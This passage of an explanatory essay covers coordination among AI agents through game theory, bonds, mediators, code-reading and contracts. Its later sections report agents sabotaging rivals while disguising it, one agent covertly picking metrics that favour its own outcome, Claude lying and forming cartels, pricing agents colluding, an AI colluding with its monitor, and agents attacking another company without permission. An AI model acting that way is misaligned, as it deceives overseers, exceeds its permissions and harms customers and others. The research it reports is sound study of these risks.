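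Reasoning about the partner helps only if the two agents' reasoning is compatible. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes pairs that kept failing to coordinate because each agent expected the other to change its choice after a mismatch, so neither did. Other pairs kept failing because both agents changed at once.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, is more optimistic about agents that plan ahead. Kang proves that, under certain assumptions about learning, agents that infer each other's strategies and weigh later rounds will end up close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. Agents that predict only the next move reach an equilibrium of the single round, but should generally fail to sustain patterns that depend on the future. Kang's simulations, in which Qwen 3.5-27B played copies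 of itself, supported these predictions. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach, so who gets the better slot remains open.

### Two selection problems for separate developers

Developers train most agents before those agents meet other developers' agents. Suppose one developer's agents alternate between 11:00 and 13:00, starting with 11:00, and another's alternate starting with 13:00. Both designs are fair and work perfectly among copies of the same agent. When the two kinds meet, they choose different times in every round and earn nothing. Like the separately trained Hanabi agents, they follow strategies from different equilibria.

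The second problem concerns priors, the probabilities an agent assigns before it has evidence about its partner. The standard theory of games with private information assumes that all players share a common prior, but agents from different developers may not. An agent can also learn little from a few observations of a stranger about what it is privately able or willing to do.

Different priors can cause a clash even if both agents reason correctly. Suppose A can announce that it is locked into 11:00. The announcement really does lock in some agents, but others are bluffing, and B can't tell which kind A is. B gets 7 if it gives way. If it insists on 13:00, it gets 10 if A is bluffing, because A then follows B, and nothing if A is locked in. B should therefore give way only if it thinks the chance that A is locked in is above 30%.

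B estimates from experience that 20% of such announcements are real, so it will insist on 13:00. A estimates 50% from its own experience and assumes that B also starts from 50%. A does have a lock and uses it, expecting B to give way. Both get nothing. If both had started from 20%, A would have foreseen the resistance and accepted 13:00, and if both had started from 50%, B would have given way.

The agents could report their priors and use the average, but that rewards lying. If both report honestly, the average is 35% and B should give way. If B instead claims a prior of zero, the average drops to 25% and B can justify insisting. A more robust approach would be for developers to agree in advance on a rule that converts data both agents can see into probabilities, at least for encounters where a clash would be very harmful.

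### Is this just ignorance about the partner?

Both problems arise because an agent doesn't know enough about its partner. Describing them in terms of priors and equilibria is useful, even if it may seem to add little, because it shows what developers would need to agree on, and developers have a chance to agree that strangers lack. This approach may encourage solutions that work only for ideal reasoners, but a method that fails even for ideal reasoners would probably fail for real agents too.

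Developers who can coordinate that closely could build one agent instead of two, which would remove both problems but create a single point of failure and concentrate power in whoever controlled the agent. Developers may also be able to agree on a rule for choosing a prior when a full agreement is out of reach, since such a rule is far shorter than instructions for every possible encounter.

A more technical objection is that two agents can't both have complete beliefs about each other. A's beliefs about B would include B's beliefs about A, so A would need a complete belief about itself. Game theorists avoid this regress by giving both agents beliefs about a single set of possible worlds, where each world specifies the facts and the contents of both agents' memories. What A thinks B thinks about A then follows from those beliefs. The agents need to share the set of worlds but not the probabilities,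 so this answers the objection but doesn't solve the problem of different priors.

The usual remedy for multiple equilibria is for developers to agree on a measure of joint welfare and build agents that maximise it and punish departures from it. This remedy also has difficulties, because there may be no equilibrium that maximises the chosen measure, and carrying out a punishment lowers welfare. A measure is still useful, since no strategy is best against every partner and something has to select an equilibrium, but agents may not be able to achieve its maximum. The folk theorem helps with this when relationships are long enough, and a threat of punishment that works never has to be carried out.

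### Different standards of fairness

Agreeing to be fair may not be enough either. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls it "normative disagreement" when agents follow different principles for choosing among outcomes that benefit them all. In the paper's example, two agents get 4 and 1 if they both choose X, 2 each if they both choose Y, and nothing otherwise.

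| Outcome | First agent | Second agent | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose X | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Y | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared fair coin | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A utilitarian standard selects X because X maximises the total payoff, an egalitarian standard selects Y because Y maximises the lower payoff, and the Nash bargaining solution selects the coin flip because it maximises the product of the payoffs. If the first agent is utilitarian and the second is egalitarian, they choose X and Y and both get nothing. Each agent's standard also happens to favour that agent, so its partner can't easily tell whether it is acting on principle or out of self-interest.

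The meeting game avoids this disagreement because it is symmetric, so every impartial standard (one that ignores which agent is which) accepts a fair coin toss. Impartial standards can also rule out some outcomes in asymmetric games. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), where no impartial standard would favour the second.

The same researchers showed the problem in simulations with learning agents. In one game, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. They earned the highest total payoff by always collecting certain coins together, but this benefited one agent more. Under a standard that also counts equality, the other agent could sometimes take a coin for itself as compensation. A utilitarian partner that punishes departures from its own standard would treat this as cheating and retaliate.

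Their remedy is a norm-adaptive agent, which accepts several standards and looks for one that its partner also accepts. Such agents cooperated significantly more in the simulations, but their flexibility can be exploited. If the second agent accepts both the utilitarian and the egalitarian standard, an owner can build a first agent that accepts only the utilitarian one and collect 4 every time. If both owners build agents that accept only the standard they prefer, both get nothing. Choosing how flexible to make an agent is therefore itself much like a battle of the sexes, and Stastny and colleagues concluded that norm-adaptive agents can't escape this trade-off between avoiding exploitation and cooperating reliably.

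### Three agents with conflicting tasks

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested what agents do when their instructions conflict. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite one shared Python program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. There were 120 four-hour runs per model.

Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals', sometimes disguising what they were doing. When an agent defended its work, the others probably saw another attack, confirming their suspicion. Different priors are an unlikely explanation, because all three agents had the same training. A shared prior doesn't help much if it is wrong, and here the agents would have done better to guess at first that the others had conflicting instructions.

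Anthropic sorted the endings into three kinds. In a settlement by force, one agent shut the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one gave up. In a truce, all three agreed to stop or settle the matter another way. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

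The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some of those runs, one agent won by force before giving the others their access back. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner. It attributed the escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated failure to consider what the others were trying to do. Truces often began when agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions. In many of these runs, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

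In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead negotiated a contest in which they would measure how well the program performed in each language and keep the winner. This way of choosing among the three outcomes looked impartial, but the choice of test mattered as much as a choice between standards of fairness. In one run, the agent assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but still favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents conceded, abandoning their original instructions.

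## What can designers do when intentions cannot be verified?

An agent that can't tell whether its partner will join may still join if it loses less by joining alone. In version 1, suppose an insurer pays 4 to any agent that joins alone. Joining then earns 10 if the partner joins and 4 if it doesn't, which is better on average than the guaranteed 6 from not joining if the partner's probability of joining is above 1/3. Without insurance, that probability must be above 0.6. Because the new threshold is below one half, joining also becomes risk-dominant, and the insurer pays nothing if both agents join.

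The same insurance lowers the threshold in version 2 from 0.75 to 0.5. It can't fix version 3, the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent whose partner joins still gets 14 by holding back and only 10 by joining.

### Making the other agent pay

Compensation works better when the agent that held back pays it. If that agent must pay the 4 in version 1, it ends up with 2 instead of 6 when it holds back and its partner does not, and the threshold falls to 0.2.

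Agents currently have few ways to impose such a debt. Sharma (2026) notes in *PACT* that existing specifications let agents establish who they are, delegate authority, record their actions and move money, but don't make one party financially liable for work it failed to deliver. Sharma's draft, an individual proposal and not an adopted standard, would add a liability clause that both parties sign and that extends to subcontractors.

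A bond is a deposit that agents pay in advance and lose if they break a promise. Suppose both agents in version 3 promise to join and each leaves a deposit of 4. If one holds back while the other joins, it ends up with 10 after losing its deposit, the same as if it had joined. An honest agent gets its deposit back, so a bond can make a promise credible when a fee charged to every sender could not.

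Even without the temptation, an agent can still doubt that others will join, and it gets nothing if it joins alone. The remaining threshold depends on the size of the bond and on when an agent loses it.

| Bond in version 3 | Threshold if holding back always forfeits the bond | Threshold if it does so only when the partner joined |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.75 |
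| 10 | 0 | 0.50 |

Joining is much riskier under a rule that spares an agent whose partner also held back, though that rule may seem fairer. Under either rule, whoever holds the money has to find out who joined. A bank record can show that a payment went through, but not that a coding agent made the edit it promised.

### Contracts that agents negotiate

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents wrote their own binding agreements. Two copies of a model crossed a board, paying for each square with a chip of the same colour, and each started with chips the other might need. They could also promise to pay for each other's moves, but those promises were not binding. Across six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, agents broke 32% of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of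 chips. The rate was 1% for Haiku and 94% for Qwen3-30B.

In some games, the players could first negotiate a contract covering particular squares. Contracts written as code, which transferred the chips automatically, raised the joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at each move, could make results worse. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a code contract and 46% with an ordinary-language contract.

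Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, on average slightly too few to finish. But agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed 1.4 further deals per game, compared with 3.0 for agents with code contracts, and usually cited the contract when they declined to trade. A binding agreement can therefore leave agents worse off if they overestimate what it covers.

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts, repeated play, and mediators that act for agents who delegate to them. Agents proposed contracts or mediators, voted on the proposals, and could refuse the winner. The dilemma scores again scale payoffs from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). In the stag hunt, each agent earns 5 if both join.

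| Arrangement | Average score in four dilemmas | Average payoff in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.67 |
| Contracts | 80% | 4.33 |
| Mediator | 70% | 4.71 |
| Same partners throughout | 59% | 4.79 |
| New partners, with recent records | 32% | 4.96 |
| New partners, with fuller records | 23% | 4.89 |

The ranking almost reverses in the stag hunt. Records did little to stop agents from defecting when they were tempted to, but they nearly solved the stag hunt, where agents only needed a reason to expect each other to join. Contracts helped least there, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B averaged only 3.53 with them. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts are too complicated for weaker models. In a stag hunt, a designer may therefore do better with a simple public record than with a stronger but more complex commitment.

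Contracts also divided the gains unevenly in the dilemmas. On the same scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114%, while GPT-4o scored 45%. A score above 100% means that a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, which is possible only at others' expense.

### Mediators and published conventions

Suppose a mediator in version 3 announces that it will join for both agents if both delegate to it, and hold back for an agent that delegates alone. An agent that delegates gets 10 if its partner also delegates, and 6 if its partner holds back, the same as if it had held back itself. Delegating is therefore never worse than holding back, however little the agent trusts its partner. But the agents must trust the mediator to follow its published plan, and they need assurance that neither can bypass it. Both agents refusing to delegate is still an equilibrium, because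 an agent gains nothing by delegating alone.

A weaker mediator only recommends actions, like the shared coin in a correlated equilibrium. A published convention can do this without a third party. For example, developers could announce that when two assistants propose different meeting slots, both will take the earlier one. Once others follow this rule, an agent gains nothing by ignoring it. A developer's announcement that its agents always join in version 2 is less convincing, because the developer would gain from being believed even if the announcement were false.

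A convention also fails if agents read it differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of an order with the delivery date 03-07-2026 and a quantity of 18. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July. The report recommends that organisations agree on what such terms mean and that both agents restate the terms before committing.

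One untested proposal is to run a language model as the mediator in secure hardware, which prevents even its operator from reading or altering the computation and can prove which code is running. Each party would submit its real limits in encrypted form. The model would output only whether a deal was possible and on what terms, so a failed negotiation would reveal little. The model could also handle conditions written in ordinary language, which a fixed formula could not.

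The hardware can't prove that the model is impartial or that it will ignore instructions hidden in one party's submission. A party could also misstate its limits, or resubmit different ones to discover the other party's limits. Any deal would still need enforcement if an agent could gain by breaking it, as in version 3. The proposal looks more useful for choosing between equilibria, such as the two meeting slots, than for making agents keep promises.

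### Identities that last

A bad record deters betrayal only if a new name is expensive. Suppose agents in version 3 trust every newcomer but refuse to join with any agent that has betrayed a partner. An agent gains 4 from a betrayal and then needs a new name, so a registration fee of at least 4 removes the profit. Honest agents pay the fee only once. The fee won't deter an agent that is about to leave for good, but starting newcomers at low stakes limits the damage such an agent can do.

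Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent to an owner whose identity any partner can check. They also propose a shared log that reveals tampering, in which each organisation signs the records of its own agents' actions. A signature shows that the organisation vouched for the record, but doesn't prove that the action happened. Since an owner can change the model behind an agent's name, making the owner liable protects partners more than attaching a reputation to the agent alone.

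### Reading a partner's code

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a single prisoner's dilemma if the players are programs that can read each other's code. One of Tennenholtz's programs joins if its partner's code is identical to its own, and otherwise holds back. In version 3, two copies of this program earn 10 each, and an owner that submits anything else gets at most 6. This is called a program equilibrium because neither owner can do better by submitting a different program.

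Matching code exactly is fragile, because renaming one variable ends cooperation. A more flexible program searches for a proof that its partner will join, and joins only if it finds one. Critch and co-authors proved in 2022, using a result in logic called Löb's theorem, that two such programs both join if the search allows long enough proofs, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Two programs that never join are also an equilibrium.

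These results don't carry over directly to language models. A's owner usually can't inspect B's weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and even with access could rarely prove what B would do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also shows that if each owner can always swap in a program that looks the same to its partner but acts differently, the only stable outcomes without randomising are those of the original game. In version 3, that means both agents hold back.

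Partial verification can still help. Suppose A is willing to join in version 3 unless a test indicates that B plans to hold back. If the test detects such a plan with probability d, B earns an average of 14 − 8d by planning to hold back. Once d reaches 0.5, this is no more than the 10 B earns by honestly joining. If the test also wrongly flags an honest B 10% of the time, B earns only 9 on average by being honest, so the test must detect at least 62.5% of plans to hold back to remove the advantage of making them. The test fails if B can recognise it and behave differently afterwards.

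A language model could also write a readable program to act for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when all names in the code were scrambled. In a second experiment, agents running on Kimi K2 wrote programs after reading their opponent's previous one. Agents told to deceive did write deceptive code, but scored little better than their opponents. These models are now old, and the approach needs a platform that runs exactly the code each agent submitted.

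### Checking actions instead of models

Opaque agents could instead send their decisions through a wrapper, a small program that makes their commitments binding. *Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras, 2026) proves what such a wrapper can guarantee in two-player stag hunts, including those with unequal payoffs, and in some stag hunts with more players. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If every agent uses the wrapper, committing to cooperate is never worse than committing to defect, and is sometimes better. An agent in version 1 would no longer need to be 60% sure of its partner. Universal cooperation is also the only equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for everyone, although worse equilibria can remain.

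The theorem does not cover version 3, which isn't a stag hunt. It also assumes a truthful "oracle", a trusted source of the information the wrapper relies on. Ondras states this condition precisely and gives one example that meets it and one that doesn't, but only sketches the secure hardware and digital identities that a real system would need. The computer-checked proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but a designer still has to ensure that the assumptions hold.

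*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent in isolation and requires each action to come with a proof that it complies with an agreed contract. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family. The agent may commit at most €2,000, must choose hotels with a rating of at least 7, and may send a passport only to the consulate. The system blocks it from booking the agency's partner hotel, which has a rating of 5, and from sending the passport to an address in a malicious email. Neither block depends on why the agent tried the action. When the agent proves that it has booked every night and obtained the visa, the system releases a €300 fee without asking the family.

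The family can use the agent without trusting it, but must trust the proof checker, the software around it, and the descriptions of what each tool does. It also relies on the contract matching what the family meant and on a separate model's hotel ratings. The system can stop an agent from exceeding its budget, but can't make the agent finish the job. An agent that does nothing loses only the fee, so a joint plan would still need enough money at stake to make joining worthwhile.

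### Training agents to value a partner's payoff

Designers can also change what an agent tries to achieve. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) gave learning agents a score that mixed their own payoff with their partner's. With weight α on the partner's payoff, the threshold in version 1 becomes 0.6 × (1 − α). Equal weight (α = 0.5) lowers it from 0.6 to 0.3, because an agent that joins alone gives up 6 but its partner still gets 6. In version 2, equal weight lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.25.

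In their simulations, pairs reached the better equilibrium more often even when only one agent had this concern. A selfish partner learned to join because the other agent kept joining. The method depends on the partner adapting. At equal weight, an agent in version 3 joins regardless of what it expects its partner to do, so a partner that always holds back can collect 14 every time. In version 1, an agent that sees a 40% chance of its partner joining will join and earn an average of 4, although it could have earned 6 by holding back.

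*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a model its own reward, made initially cooperative models opportunistic. Models trained with Advantage Alignment, which accounts for how the other agent learns, achieved higher joint payoffs in three two-player dilemmas and resisted exploitation by greedy agents.

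In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), Anderson writes that training agents for group work creates other risks. Fully cooperative training may teach them to defer to a group even when it is doing something wrong, while competitive training may encourage conflict and exploitation. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed cartels and refused refunds in a business simulation after training meant to help it withstand hostile agents. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to that training and to business-specific training. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either.

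### When agents should not coordinate

Measures that help agents cooperate can also help them collude against others. Suppose the two agents in version 3 are competing sellers, where "joining" means keeping prices high and "holding back" means undercutting the other seller. The sellers earn more if both join, but their customers are better off if neither does. Bonds, mediators and lasting identities would help this cartel just as they help a useful joint plan.

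Anthropic tested three to eight agents in a pricing game where each had the same wholesale cost and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

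Older pricing software seems to have had similar effects in real markets. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors. In markets with two or three sellers, margins rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma to model collusion, for example between an AI system and another that is supposed to monitor it. In their simulations, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other, so transparency that reassures partners can also help them collude.

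In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents coordinated without permission in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Anderson warns against responding to such incidents by treating collusion as the only danger. Agents that resist influence from a group may also persist with their own tasks and come into conflict, while agents that cooperate easily may be easy to exploit. Adding another model to penalise bad behaviour may only teach agents to hide it if the behaviour still earns reward.

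Reid and colleagues sort controls on collusion by who can apply them. A company can limit free-form messages between agents and review its own agents' messages and written reasoning. But companies often profit from collusion at their customers' expense, so a marketplace's rules need to make these controls compulsory. The marketplace can also look for synchronised price changes across sellers and automatically suspend trading. On the open internet, where no one sets common rules, there may be nobody who can impose such controls.

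Withholding contracts and mediators would not have stopped Anthropic's sellers, which needed only a public list of prices. A regulator can at least read a written contract or a mediator's published plan, and a service that enforces contracts could refuse to enforce any that fix prices for outsiders.
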